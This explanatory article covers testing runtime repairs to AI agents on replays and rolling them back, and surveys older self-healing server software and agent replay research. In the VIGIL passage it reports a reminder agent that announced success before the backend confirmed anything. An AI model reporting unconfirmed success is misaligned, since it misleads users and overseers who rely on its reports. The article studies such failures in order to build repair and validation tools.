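# Testing an agent's repair on a replay before applying it, and rolling back when it fails

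## What a runtime repair to an agent is

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools. At each step, the model reads a text record of the run so far and writes either a message or a call to a tool, such as a web search, a shell command, or a bank's deposit function. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the record for the model to read at the next step. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost.

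The software around the model is the agent's harness. It holds the prompts, tool definitions, memory, and the code that controls what input the model receives and when a run stops. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) similarly divides an agent into a foundation model and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A good harness also keeps a trace, an ordered record of every model request and reply, tool call and tool result.

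A runtime repair is a change to an agent already in service, or to a run still in progress, in response to a failure that a person or a monitor has observed. Such repairs mostly change the harness or the course of the run rather than the model, because retraining is expensive. In *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort about 57,780 development records (issues, code changes, release notes) from 30 popular open-source agents, and classed 45.3% of them as harness-related. People checked the model's sorting, but the percentage is still approximate. All 30 projects had such records, and the flaws affected many parts of the harness, including tool interfaces and permissions.

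### How an early mistake spreads

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to deposit a $25 check and then close the customer's bank account. The agent calls the deposit tool without the argument `check_amount`, so the deposit fails and the account cannot be closed. The agent then makes the same malformed call again. Self-repair does not help, because the agent concludes that something is wrong with the account information and repeats the call. A human operator completes the task by remembering the loop, supplying the missing argument and delaying the closure until the deposit has posted.

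Errors spread because the model's output becomes part of its later input, so a wrong belief at one step becomes a premise at the next. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household, where an agent must put a clean mug on the coffee table. At step 3, the agent wrongly decides that the mug is in a cabinet. It then opens one cabinet after another until it runs out of budget at step 55.

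Zhao and colleagues measured how far mistakes precede failure on the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under company rules. Of 83 failed runs, 78 contained a wrong or missing tool action. The earliest one came a median of 4 required steps before the end, and at most 26. On average, 3.2 more violated checks followed it. The first error may not have caused all the later ones, though in the deposit case the link is clear. For a repair, this means the last visible error is often the wrong one to fix.

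AgentTether, a system by the same authors, is designed to automate what the human operator did. It intercepts calls to the model and the tools and divides the trace into units, each containing what the agent observed, the reasoning it wrote, its action and the result. It links units that share a record or an error message, so that a late failure can be traced to the step it depended on. Two anomaly detectors mark suspicious stretches. One was trained on 21,143 successful runs on other kinds of task, and the other compares the steps of the run with each other. A second language model reads the marked stretches, names a root cause and writes short guidance, which is added to the context of a new attempt.

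However, guidance loses its effect as a rerun goes on. Zhao and colleagues checked 173 guided reruns for the first step at which the agent broke one of its new instructions. This had happened by the fifth tool call in 29% of the reruns, and by about the thirteenth in half. AgentTether can therefore also monitor the rerun and add reminders after tool results. With all its features on and up to three further attempts per task, it repaired 85 of 123 tasks that had failed at first, compared with 53 for plain reruns with no feedback. Most of the difference came from banking, where AgentTether repaired 49 of 83 tasks and plain reruns repaired 22. In retail, plain reruns already repaired 23 of 26. The reminders also did some harm. Thirteen banking tasks succeeded only with them, but three succeeded only without them. In those three, the reminders fired about 29 times per task, which seems to have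 kept the agent replanning when it should have acted.

### What a repair can change

AgentTether's guidance is about the lightest repair possible, because it changes only the next actions of one run. It affects one task for one customer and disappears when the run ends.

A change to the standing instructions reaches much further. If the bank adds a rule to the agent's prompt that no account may close while a deposit is pending, the agent reads that rule in every later session, including those where nothing was wrong, until someone removes it. Changes to memory, which is what an agent keeps from one task to the next, vary more in their reach. *ReCreate* (2026) cites ExpeL, a method that distils past runs into rules for later ones. Such a rule lasts until the system revises or discards it, and it affects one user or all of them depending on who shares the memory.

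A repair can also change a tool's definition. Chen and colleagues list argument validation and better error messages among the usual fixes. Either could have helped with the deposit, since the tool could reject a call without an amount and name the missing field. Such a change lasts until the tool's next version and affects every agent that calls it. Other tool changes are much more local, as in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), where a coding agent writes its own tools during a task to suit the issue it is working on.

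A deeper kind of repair changes the harness code. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes tool updates, which may involve code but revise an operation the agent can use, from architecture updates, which change how the system organizes and controls execution. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that makes architecture updates by rewriting the source code for routing, state management and dispatch. Every session on the deployment then runs on the new code until another version replaces it.

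Last, a repair can change the live state of a running program, which is whatever the process holds in memory, such as open connections, counters and session objects. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) describes a debugger that lets an agent evaluate expressions inside a program that has just thrown an error. Those expressions can call functions that change the program. The change affects everyone the process serves until the next restart, when it is lost unless the program has saved it.

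Repairs that affect more sessions should get more testing, because a bad hint spoils one rerun, but a bad prompt rule can damage thousands of sessions that would have worked without it.

### The cycle

Programmers built repair cycles for ordinary software well before language models. For an agent, the full cycle runs in this order:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Traces of live runs, error logs, complaints | A recorded failure |
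| Diagnose | The failed trace and the harness files | A suspected step and a suspected cause |
| Propose | The diagnosis | A candidate: a concrete change, not yet accepted |
| Save | The current agent and its environment | A checkpoint: a copy to which the system can return |
| Test on a replay | The candidate and a set of recorded cases | A pass or fail for each case |
| Apply | A candidate that passed | A changed agent in service |
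| Validate again | Health checks and new live behaviour | A verdict on the change in use |
| Keep or reverse | That verdict and the checkpoint | The repaired agent, or the old one restored |

Suppose the candidate is the stricter deposit tool. The run with the $25 check is the target case, the recorded failure that the candidate should fix. Recorded runs in which deposits went through are protected cases, which the candidate must not break. A replay runs these cases again with the new tool definition, wholly or partly from the trace. A checker determines whether each run succeeded; it may be a test, a comparison of final account balances, or another model acting as judge. An acceptance rule then determines whether the results are good enough to accept the candidate. For example, it may require that the target case pass and no protected case fail. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a compact version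 of this test, in which a developer reproduces a failure under a fixed fault, applies a fix and reruns the agent against the same fault.

Post-apply validation is the second round of checks, run after the change goes live. If the checks fail, a rollback returns the agent and its environment to the checkpoint.

Diagnosing a failure is harder in an agent than in a conventional program, where the logic is in the code and an error often points to a line of it. An agent's behaviour is determined only at run time, by prompts, retrieved text and the model's own output, so Chen and colleagues argue that a failure usually cannot be traced directly to a place in the harness. Their system, HarnessFix, first links each step of the trace to the prompt template, tool specification or code that shaped it. It then picks from a fixed set of repairs, writes a patch and accepts it only after checking for regressions,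 where something that used to work gets worse. On four benchmarks, it improved on the original harnesses by 6.3% to 18.4%.

### Why agents are harder to repair than programs

A conventional program that failed on an input will normally fail on it again, so a pass after a patch is decent evidence that the patch worked. But an agent may do better on a second try without any repair, because language models choose their output partly at random. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the 53 tasks that recovered under blind reruns had received no repair. In the experiments of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), returning flagged runs to a checkpoint and sampling the model again rescued 16% of them. Any repair's success rate should therefore be compared with the recovery rate from rerunning alone.

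Success is also hard to check. A program repair usually comes with tests that define the right answer, but many agent tasks have nothing equivalent, and a run that ends well may still have skipped a required step or changed something without authority. This problem is easy to miss on benchmarks because they label each run as a success or failure. In the AgentTether experiments, the benchmark determined which runs had failed and so needed repair, but a bank that deployed the system would have to get that information from somewhere else. Knowing that a run failed is also of little help in repairing it. When Zhao and colleagues gave the agent only the evaluator's assessment of its failed run, it recovered 48 of the 123 tasks, slightly fewer than with no feedback.

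Restoring an agent's files does not undo its effects on the outside world, such as messages sent, money moved or records edited. Mistakes in these actions are therefore the hardest to undo, and they also seem to matter most to whether the agent succeeds. *SABER* (2025) statistically analyzes τ-bench runs, separating actions that change the environment from actions that do not. Each additional deviation in an environment-changing action was associated with a fall in the odds of success of up to 92% in the airline tasks and up to 96% in retail. Deviations in the other actions made little or no difference.

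### How much of the cycle runs without people

Repairs are most automated when the change is short-lived. AgentTether writes guidance and injects it without human involvement, but the guidance is only text in the context of a rerun. HarnessFix accepts lasting patches automatically, but on benchmarks rather than in a service with customers.

Zhang and Jiang's debugger uses an agent to repair ordinary programs, but a harness is also a program, so the same obstacles apply to repairing one. Zhang and Jiang divide the work into six stages: record the error (L0), diagnose it (L1), recommend an action (L2), modify the source (L3), reproduce the failure before the patch and show that it is gone afterwards (L4), and activate the patch and recover the failed call (L5). L0 to L3 have working implementations. L4 is an instruction in the agent's prompt, and the project's test confirms that the instruction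 is there but doesn't check whether the agent follows it. They report no general mechanism for L5.

Rewriting a Python source file does not change the functions already loaded in memory. A restart or a controlled reload may bring in the new code, but each poses its own risks to live state. Repeating the failed call is safe only if one knows what the call did before it failed. Zhang and Jiang have not measured how often the debugger's repairs are correct.

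*VIGIL* (Cruz) describes a maintenance program that supervises other agents from outside by reading their logs. In its December 2025 version, VIGIL saved a revised prompt and a proposed code change as files and left the running agent untouched. A person had to start each round. In all 12 cases of the demonstration, a reminder agent announced success before the backend had confirmed anything. In a rerun with the changes in place, it did so in none of 12. The result is clear, but it covers one agent with one fault and gives little evidence about the steps that VIGIL left to others.

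The later version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, moves from a single agent to a fleet and looks for failures that emerge only across sessions. It also checks the code changes it proposes. All 100 changes generated from a set of real coding runs were valid Python and ran in a clean environment, though code can pass both checks without fixing the fault. Cruz's abstract doesn't mention automatic application, so the newer version, like the older one, appears not to apply its changes automatically.

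MOSS covers more of the cycle than any of these. It replays a batch of production failures against the candidate version in temporary copies of the agent, swaps it in, and rolls back if a health probe fails. In a test on the agent system OpenClaw, one pass raised the mean score on four tasks from 0.25 to 0.61. *MOSS* reports that the gain came "without human intervention", although the design requires the user's consent before the swap.

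## How earlier software tested repairs on recorded failures

In the 2000s, researchers working on server reliability built most of the repair cycle for ordinary programs such as mail servers, databases and web browsers. They wanted a service to survive a fault without waiting days for a programmer to fix it. Their systems differ mainly in how they use the recorded failure.

### Going back, fixing, and running the requests again

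*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) addresses mistakes by the people who run servers, which it cites as the root cause of roughly 20% to 50% of outages. An administrator who sets up a spam filter wrongly may lose mail for hours before finding the error. Restoring a backup brings back the old configuration but erases everything that has arrived since the backup was made. In Brown and Patterson's method, the system first rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a snapshot from before the mistake. The operator then repairs the server, changing whatever she likes. Finally, the repaired server replays the requests that users have made since the snapshot.

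To make replay possible, a proxy in front of the mail server records each request before the server handles it, as one of 13 operations such as delivering or deleting a message. It stores what the user asked for but not the server's changes to the disk, because reapplying those changes would write the damage back over the repair. It also gives every message a permanent name, because the numbers that mail programs normally use shift whenever a folder changes.

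A repaired server should produce different results, so a difference between the two runs does not necessarily indicate a problem. Brown and Patterson's system checks only the output that users had already seen. If the corrected filter removes a message that someone has read, the system leaves an explanation in the mailbox. Later requests are harder to replay because users based them on what they had seen. If a user deleted a message after reading it, and the message has different text in the replay, the system cancels the deletion and tells the user. It also does not retry a request that the user saw fail, because the user has probably worked around the failure, for example by creating a folder with another name after learning that the first was illegal.

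The prototype took nearly ten minutes to rewind a store with 10,000 simulated users. It then replayed their requests only about 1.3 times as fast as they had arrived at peak load. The prototype uses replay to recover users' work after a repair the operator already trusts, not to determine whether the repair is good. Brown and Patterson had not yet tested the tool with real operators.

### Re-executing in an altered environment

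Rx, which Qin, Tucek and colleagues presented in *Rx* (2005), does without the operator. It makes a copy of a running server's memory and files at short intervals, 200 milliseconds in most of the experiments. After a crash, it works as follows:

1. The operating system reports an error, such as an attempt to use forbidden memory.
2. Rx returns the server to a recent checkpoint.
3. It changes something in the program's surroundings. It may add spare space around blocks of memory so that an overrun does no harm, fill new blocks with zeros, or alter the timing of the program's threads. As a last resort, it drops some user requests.
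4. A proxy sends the server the requests that arrived after the checkpoint and holds back new ones. If a client already has its answer, the proxy discards the second one.
5. If the server gets past the point of the crash, Rx switches the changes off. Otherwise it tries another change or an older checkpoint, and eventually gives up and restarts the program.

Most of these changes are safe by construction. A program that requests 100 bytes of memory should still work if it gets 120, so Rx can add padding without first testing whether it breaks something else. There is no similar guarantee that adding a sentence to an agent's prompt won't break something else.

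Qin and colleagues tested Rx on four server programs with six bugs, two of which they had planted. Rx survived all six, with average recovery times between 0.017 and 0.161 seconds. They also ran the same rollback without changing the environment, and this comparison is the most useful part of the study for anyone repairing agents. Five of the bugs were deterministic, so the same request always caused the same crash, and plain re-execution could not recover from them. The sixth was a data race in the MySQL database that depended on the timing of threads, and plain re-execution recovered from it 40% of the time. The MySQL bug most resembles an agent failure. Qin and colleagues had to take MySQL's checkpoints less often because frequent checkpoints made the race disappear in normal running.

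Rx can't fix a slow memory leak by going back a few hundred milliseconds, and it may not help with errors in a program's logic. It also records a recovery as successful if the server goes wrong without triggering an error report. There is some disagreement about how many bugs the method could address. Qin and colleagues cite a study in which about 56% of faults in the Apache web server depended on the environment. *ASSURE* (Sidiroglou, Laadan and colleagues, 2009) cites earlier work in which over 86% of application faults did not. Definitions of "environment" vary, and Rx's is unusually broad, so the two figures may conflict less than they seem to.

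### Testing a patch before relying on it

Rx remembers which change helped, but it leaves the bug in place, so the program has to crash and recover again the next time. First-Aid, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2009), generates a patch to stop the bug from recurring. After a crash caused by a memory bug, it rolls back the program and re-executes it with some changes that should prevent a particular type of bug from appearing and others that should expose it. From the results, First-Aid works out the type of bug and which memory objects trigger it, and uses this to generate the patch. It also validates that the patch has consistent effects. This matters because a change in where the data lands can be enough to make a memory crash go away for one run.

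ASSURE comes closest to the verify-then-apply designs for agents. It reuses the error-handling code that most programs already contain, even though that code wasn't written for the error that has just occurred. Before deployment, ASSURE feeds the program malformed input and records which functions return error values and what those values are. These functions are its candidate "rescue points". A patch makes the program save its state when it enters one of these functions. If the fault recurs later, the program restores that state and the function returns its usual error.

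In one Apache bug, bad input crashed the server while it was handling a file listing. ASSURE's patch made a function three levels up the call stack return 502, the ordinary code for a proxy error, so one request failed but the server kept running.

ASSURE tests the patch on a separate copy of the application. The live server sends the copy its latest checkpoint and a log of all inputs since then. The copy replays the log with the patch in place, and ASSURE checks whether the program survives the fault. It then runs the user's own tests, such as whether a shop's customers can still place orders, and measures the patch's effect on speed. If the patch fails, ASSURE tries the next function up the chain of calls. Once a patch passes, ASSURE inserts it while the live program keeps running.

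The logged failure is the target case, and the user's tests serve as the protected cases. Sidiroglou and colleagues tested ASSURE on eight real bugs in six server applications, and it found a working rescue point for each. Producing, testing and installing a patch took between 15 and 92 seconds on average, depending on the bug. During that time the live server was still exposed to the same fault and might have had to restart if it recurred. For MySQL, the nearest rescue point passed the first two checks but failed the speed test because it triggered too many checkpoints, so ASSURE used one a level higher.

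### Scoring patches in use

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim and colleagues, 2009) presents ClearView, which tests its patches on the running application. ClearView patches compiled Windows programs and needs no source code.

ClearView first observes normal runs and collects invariants, which are properties that held every time the program reached a given instruction. For example, a number used as a length might never be negative. While the program is in use, one monitor detects writes outside the bounds of a memory block, and another detects jumps to code that the program should not run. When either monitor detects a failure, it terminates the program and reports where the failure occurred.

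ClearView needs more than one failure to produce a patch. After the first, it adds checks on the invariants near the reported location and collects data the next several times the failure occurs. It looks for invariants that always held in normal runs but broke in the failed ones. For each of these, it generates several candidate patches that force the invariant to hold, either by correcting a value in memory or by changing the path the program takes.

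ClearView then applies a candidate patch and ranks it by whether the program fails or crashes while the patch is in place. It always keeps the highest-ranked patch active, so it can replace a patch long after first applying it. Two features reduce the risk of testing on live machines. The monitors can still stop an attack if the patch doesn't work, and a patch acts only when its invariant is violated, so it doesn't affect most normal runs.

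DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, hired the company Sparta to attack ClearView. The target computers ran the Firefox browser and shared what ClearView learned, so that lessons from attacks on a few machines could protect the rest. Sparta's red team wrote ten exploits, each designed to make Firefox run the attacker's code, and used them repeatedly.

ClearView blocked every attack. For seven of the ten exploits, it also found a patch that kept Firefox working through the attack, and changes to its configuration later produced patches for two more. Some candidate patches had no effect or crashed the browser, and the ranking eliminated them. The red team tried but failed to make ClearView apply a patch when there was no attack, and couldn't find a legitimate input that the final patched browser handled wrongly. Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software* gives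 an average of about five minutes from the first attack to a successful patch. Perkins and colleagues put the usual wait for a fix from a program's maintainers at 28 days.

These are good results from a hostile test, but they cover a narrow class of failure, since all ten exploits were attempts to inject code, which the monitors were built to catch. The ranking also depends on the quality of the signal used to score patches. A patch that keeps the browser running but corrupts a page would score well until someone complained. Repairs that pass a weak check are a recurring problem in automatic patching.

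### Driving a changed program with an old log

ASSURE's patch changes what the program does only when the fault recurs, which is about where the log ends, so the patched program matches the log for nearly the whole replay. Most other patches are harder to test this way because they may change the program's behaviour much earlier, and the rest of the log may then no longer match.

Suppose a log holds the results of a server's requests to the operating system: a message from the network, the time of day, then another message. The patched server checks the length of the first message and opens a settings file to look up the limit, but the log has no result for opening that file. If the replay returns the logged results in order, the server gets the time of day when it expects a file, and everything after that is wrong too. *Replay Debugging* (Honarmand and Torrellas, 2014) points out that programmers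 hunting for a bug usually want to add variables or print some state, and that even these changes make the log inconsistent with the program.

Replaying a log with a modified program is known as mutable replay. *Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) presents DORA, a system that does this. The modified program may contain extra print statements, debugging information or a patch for the bug. DORA searches for the execution of the modified program that differs least from the log, allowing for operations that the change has added, removed or altered. In the example, the best match would treat the settings file as an addition and still match the time of day and the second message to the log.

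This kind of search depends on the two versions being mostly alike. CPS-VO's *Toward Trustworthy Mutable Replay for Security Patches*, a project description, likewise aims to handle only the modest code changes typical of critical patches. It proposes to analyse the program and transform the log to fit the new version.

Kravets and Tsafrir, in *Feasibility of Mutable Replay for Automated Regression Testing of Security Updates*, consider the same technique as a check for regressions. They would run the unpatched and patched versions of the software on the same recording and compare the two, while tolerating legitimate differences. As in Brown and Patterson's work, someone still has to define which differences are legitimate. The recording also can't show what clients would have sent next if the patched server had answered differently.

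### What an agent changes

Rx, ASSURE and ClearView usually detected a failure through a crash or a memory violation. Perkins and colleagues reported that ClearView's monitors never mistook a normal run for a failed one. An agent can fail while every program around it works correctly, as VIGIL's reminder agent did when it announced success too early. If a system ranked repairs to such an agent by whether it crashed, a useless repair could stay ranked first indefinitely.

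These systems could also reproduce failures from logged inputs. ASSURE records a program's interactions with its environment, including the order of dependent ones, and can then repeat the run exactly. An agent's replay can reuse the language model's logged replies in the same way, but those replies answered the old prompt. Once a repair changes the prompt, the model has to answer again, and its answers are partly random, so one successful replay is weaker evidence for an agent's repair than for one of ASSURE's patches. The agent's later steps also depend on the new answers, so the rest of the log may stop being relevant much sooner than after a small code patch.

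Finally, most of the state was on machines that the systems controlled. In the ASSURE experiments, between 1.8 and 26 milliseconds passed from checkpoint to rollback, usually less time than a single request took, so there was little chance that anything had reached a client. An agent's run can include many calls to other organisations' services, which a local rollback cannot undo. Brown and Patterson avoided this problem by choosing a mail store that received and held messages for its own users. They said they did not intend to tackle "unsending e-mail on the Internet", but an agent with a mail tool routinely sends e-mail.

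## Recording a run and replaying it

Agent researchers use "replay" for four procedures that keep different amounts of the original run, so passing a replay means something different in each.

| Procedure | What stays as it was | What happens anew |
|---|---|---|
| Full playback | Every model reply and tool result | Only the harness code runs |
| Prefix replay | Everything before a chosen step | Model replies and tool results from that step on |
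| Fresh rerun | The task, the starting state and the configuration | The whole run, in an isolated copy |
| Simulated run | The simulator's rules and the starting state | The agent's actions and the simulator's responses |

In a full playback, the harness runs again from the start, but every model or tool call returns the answer stored in the trace. The agent that called the bank's deposit tool without an amount will therefore leave out the amount every time. Full playback takes little compute and is useful for testing a change that shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour, such as a new log format, because any new or altered request points to a mistake in the change. It can't test a new prompt, because that requires new replies from the model.

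A prefix replay uses stored answers until just before the faulty call, then adds the candidate repair and lets the live model choose what to do. This works well for guidance aimed at one step but less well for a rule in the standing prompt, because the repaired agent would have read that rule from the beginning, and the stored replies come from an agent that hadn't.

In a fresh rerun, the agent gets the same customer request and the same account balances in a separate copy of the bank's system. Of the procedures that use the real tools, this is the closest to how the repaired agent will work in service. However, the agent may never run into the original problem, and then the rerun doesn't test the repair.

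A simulated run replaces the bank with a program that imitates it. The simulator can respond to any action its rules cover, including actions nobody has recorded. The less accurately it imitates the bank, the weaker the evidence a pass provides that the repair will work.

### What SymTrace records

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe SymTrace, a prefix-replay system for groups of agents that work on a task together by passing messages. SymTrace attaches itself to the harness at two boundaries, where the harness calls a model and where it calls a tool. It copies each request and answer but otherwise leaves the run alone. At the end, it has a bundle of six items:

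S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

T is the task, s₀ the initial state and c the configuration. G is a graph of the run's events, with links showing which events supplied data to others or triggered them. O is the order of the events, and R holds the recorded requests and answers. SymTrace stores O separately because the graph may allow several orders. For example, if two agents look up unrelated facts, either could go first, but a faithful replay has to follow the original order.

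The replay works like this:

1. SymTrace restarts the original agent software with the same task, initial state and configuration.
2. When the software calls a model or a tool, SymTrace intercepts the call and fetches the next record.
3. It checks that the call comes at the recorded position and that the request has the same content once both are in a standard format.
4. If they match, SymTrace returns the stored answer, and the software carries on to its next call. If they don't, it stops and reports where the run diverged.
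5. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds the repair guidance to the request and sends it to the live model. Everything after that is live too.

SymTrace uses the log only for the part of the run before the repair, where any difference from the log is an error. It therefore never searches further down the log for a record that fits better, unlike DORA, which did so for modified programs.

Because SymTrace restarts the software, it also doesn't have to save the framework's internal objects. The same code should rebuild them when given the same answers. This works only if the code and configuration haven't changed, the code behaves deterministically between calls, and the log includes everything that affected the run. A harness that reads the clock or draws a random number without logging the result can violate the last condition.

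Replaying stored answers restores what the agent saw, but not the changes it made to the outside world. Suppose the original agent created a web page at step 3. The replay returns the stored message that the page exists without creating it, so a live agent that tries to edit the page at step 8 will fail. To avoid this, the developer can reset the website and create the page again, or restore a saved copy of the site. Luan and colleagues kept every failure in their experiment, whether or not it depended on such outside state.

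### How often the failure comes back

Luan and colleagues ran three multi-agent frameworks (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One) on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures from 600 runs. For each failure, three people independently marked the earliest step where an error could be acted on, and a fourth made the final choice. All three picked the same step in about 74% of cases, so choosing where to start the live part of a replay is partly a matter of judgement.

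For each failure, Luan and colleagues made three fresh reruns and three prefix replays that ran live from the marked step. None of these runs included a repair. A language model judged whether each run reproduced the original failure.

| | Fresh rerun | SymTrace replay |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that reproduced the failure | 67.97% | 80.78% |
| Cases in which all three attempts did | 41.42% | 52.43% |

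Prefix replay is clearly better, but about a fifth of the replays still didn't reproduce the original failure, and in nearly half of the cases at least one of the three replays didn't. Those replays didn't necessarily succeed, because the agents could also fail in some other way. But a developer who applied a useless repair and only checked whether the old error was gone would see it disappear in roughly one replay in five.

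Part of the reason is that the failing step runs live, so a replay reproduces the failure only if the model makes the same mistake again. The experiment used a temperature of 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness in a model's choice of words, but the answers still varied. On one task, three replays with identical beginnings ended in three different unsupported answers. On another, Wikipedia's interface had accepted the original agent's requests but rejected the replayed agent's with code 429 (too many requests).

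In 71% of cases, SymTrace reused only two or three events, and its advantage over a fresh rerun was 9.8 percentage points per attempt. The advantage was 17.8 points with four to eight reused events and 25.7 points with nine or more. The advantage should grow in this way if the recorded history helps to cause the failure, but cases with more reused events may also differ in other ways.

Luan and colleagues checked 72 of the judge's verdicts and found five definite errors, all real reproductions that the judge had missed. The true reproduction rate is therefore probably a little higher than 80.78%. But they put the overall error rate at about 3%, or 7% if every uncertain verdict was wrong, which is too low to explain all the missing failures.

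### Using replay to find the fault

Replay can also help to find the step that needs repair. This is easiest when a program can enforce the rules of the task exactly, as in the puzzles that Mazaheri (2026), in *REPOT*, uses. A language model writes a short Python program that prints a complete plan, and REPOT walks through the plan in a simulator until it reaches an illegal move. Mazaheri calls this verified replay and defines it as

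REPLAY(E, s₀, π) = (P, sₖ₋₁, εₖ)

Here E is the simulator, s₀ the starting state, π the plan and k the position of the first illegal action. The replay returns the legal actions before action k (P), the state they lead to (sₖ₋₁) and the simulator's error message (εₖ). If the whole plan is legal, k is one more than the number of actions, and the message is empty.

For example, suppose that block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the arm can hold only one block. The model proposes six actions:

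| Step | Action | Result of the replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Legal; the arm holds C |
| 2 | Put down C | Legal; the arm is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | Legal; the arm holds A |
| 4 | Pick up B | Illegal; the arm already holds A |
| 5 | Stack B on C | Not tried |
| 6 | Stack A on B | Not tried |

So k is 4, P contains the first three actions, and in the returned state the arm holds A while B and C are on the table. REPOT sends the model this state, the recent legal moves, the error and the moves now available, and asks for the rest of the plan. A correct answer would be to put down A, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A and stack it on B. REPOT then replays the new actions from the saved state to check them too.

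The simulator is deterministic, so the replay always gives the same result and needs no model calls. But the replay finds the first illegal action, which isn't always the first mistake. In the example, the plan went wrong at step 3, when the arm picked up A too early. The repair can undo that by putting A down, but a bank agent that had closed the wrong account would have no action to undo it.

Mazaheri compared REPOT with a plain retry on 775 puzzles. In the plain retry, a model whose first plan failed wrote another from scratch. Both methods allowed at most two model calls. REPOT did better with Gemini 3.5 Flash (87.7% against 84.1%) and worse with GPT-5.4-mini (61.4% against 68.0%). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with GPT-5.4-mini at a medium reasoning setting, the differences were within sampling noise.

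Mazaheri accounts for the mixed results with a simple model. Let p be the chance that the first plan works, and q the chance that it fails but has a useful beginning. Let r be the chance of completing the plan from such a beginning. A fresh retry after a failure succeeds with probability b on average, and with probability b′ when the failed plan had no useful beginning. REPOT should win when

q(r − b) > (1 − p − q)(b − b′)

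The left side is what REPOT gains by keeping useful beginnings, and the right side is what it loses in the other failures. A weaker model tends to go wrong earlier, which makes q smaller, so starting again is often better.

Most agent tasks have no simulator that can check each step. *STAR* (Wang, Liao and Wu, 2026) instead divides the work into four stages. Its agents, which look for the causes of outages in systems built from many small services, collect evidence, form hypotheses, analyze how the fault spread and write a report. When STAR changes the output of one stage, it reruns only the later stages. If it changes the hypotheses, for example, it reruns the analysis and the report.

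When a run looks badly wrong, STAR uses these partial reruns to decide which stage to repair. It tries several patches for each stage, starting with the evidence, and reruns the later stages after each patch. It then scores the new run for consistency with the evidence and the system's layout. STAR picks the earliest stage where the best patch raises the score by at least a set margin.

Wang and colleagues call this replay deterministic, but a language model generates the later stages anew each time, so a patch can score well by luck. Taking the best of several patches makes that more likely. On a public set of injected faults, with GPT-5 as the model, STAR raised the share of outages in which one agent system ranked the true cause first from 37.2% to 56.2%, and raised another system's share from 23.8% to 48.7%. These gains are large, but the original systems they were measured against had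 no repair rounds, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts.

### How a replay drifts from the original

A replay can carry out the recorded actions again in a clean copy of the environment instead of returning stored tool results. This rebuilds the outside state as well as the agent's view of it, if the environment behaves as it did before. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how often that is true in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone, music, email and payment apps that an agent operates by writing code.

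They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 and reran the recorded code without a language model. In one condition, they used the archive's declared settings, including its random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random values. In the other, they also reset the random generator to that seed before every interaction. They replayed each run twice in each condition, for a total of 284 replays. A case counted as a match only if both replays agreed with the archive.

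| What had to match | Declared settings | Reset before each interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The remaining case in the bottom row ran out of time. Under the strictest check, 29 cases failed with the declared settings. Of these, 25 differed because of login tokens, the temporary credentials that an app issues after a password login. AppWorld chooses a token's expiry time at random, so the printed text changed. When Liu and Lu let the code continue, 24 of the 25 cases ended with the right database changes and verdict. In the other four failures, the printed output and verdict matched, but the phone app's database contained different records, including password-reset codes.

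Ignoring the token text is reasonable for fixed code, which carries on regardless of what it prints. But a live agent reads the output and might respond differently to a different token or expiry message. Liu and Lu's experiment had no live agent, so it couldn't show whether this happens.

Even the strictest check can miss important state. In one case with 20 logins, the replay under the declared settings and the replay with the generator reset each time both passed every check, and their database records matched. But with the resets, all the logins had produced the same token, as in the original logs, while under the declared settings they had produced 20 different ones. The comparison of outputs missed this difference because the recorded code printed only the first token. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program after each replay. It logged out of the latest session and tried to use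 the first token to add a playlist. The request succeeded under the declared settings. After the resets, the app rejected it because the first token was also the latest one, and logging out had invalidated it. A repair tested from these two states could pass in one and fail in the other.

The evaluator can also interfere with the comparison. When Liu and Lu exported the database changes after running AppWorld's evaluator in the same process, matches in the reset condition fell from 68 to 58 because the evaluator had changed which database the export function read. The original data were intact, and exporting them directly restored all ten matches.

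These results come from one old version of AppWorld and one family of agents. Liu and Lu also replayed 12 cases from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and found no differences. About three quarters of the tool calls in those cases were file operations, which can drift in fewer ways than logins and expiring tokens.

### Measuring the match

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose measuring a "replay certificate" before drawing conclusions from a replay. This is the rate at which runs from the restored state agree with a reference run when both follow the same fixed rule for choosing actions. The reference can be the original run, continued from that point, or a separate run that rebuilds the state from the recorded steps.

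They use 24 saved states from AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools can be set to fail at random, to show why the choice of reference matters. The test used no language model. They restored five copies of each state, gave every process the same random seed as the live run, and let all of them continue. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they disagreed with the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

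The saved states did not include the live run's position in its sequence of random numbers, so each copy started again from the first number. The copies therefore hit the same tool failures as each other, but not the same ones as the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

The final grade was the same in every condition because the fixed rule retried failed calls until they worked. A test that checked only the grade would therefore have missed the problem. A language model might change its plan after an extra tool failure, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp haven't measured how often that happens.

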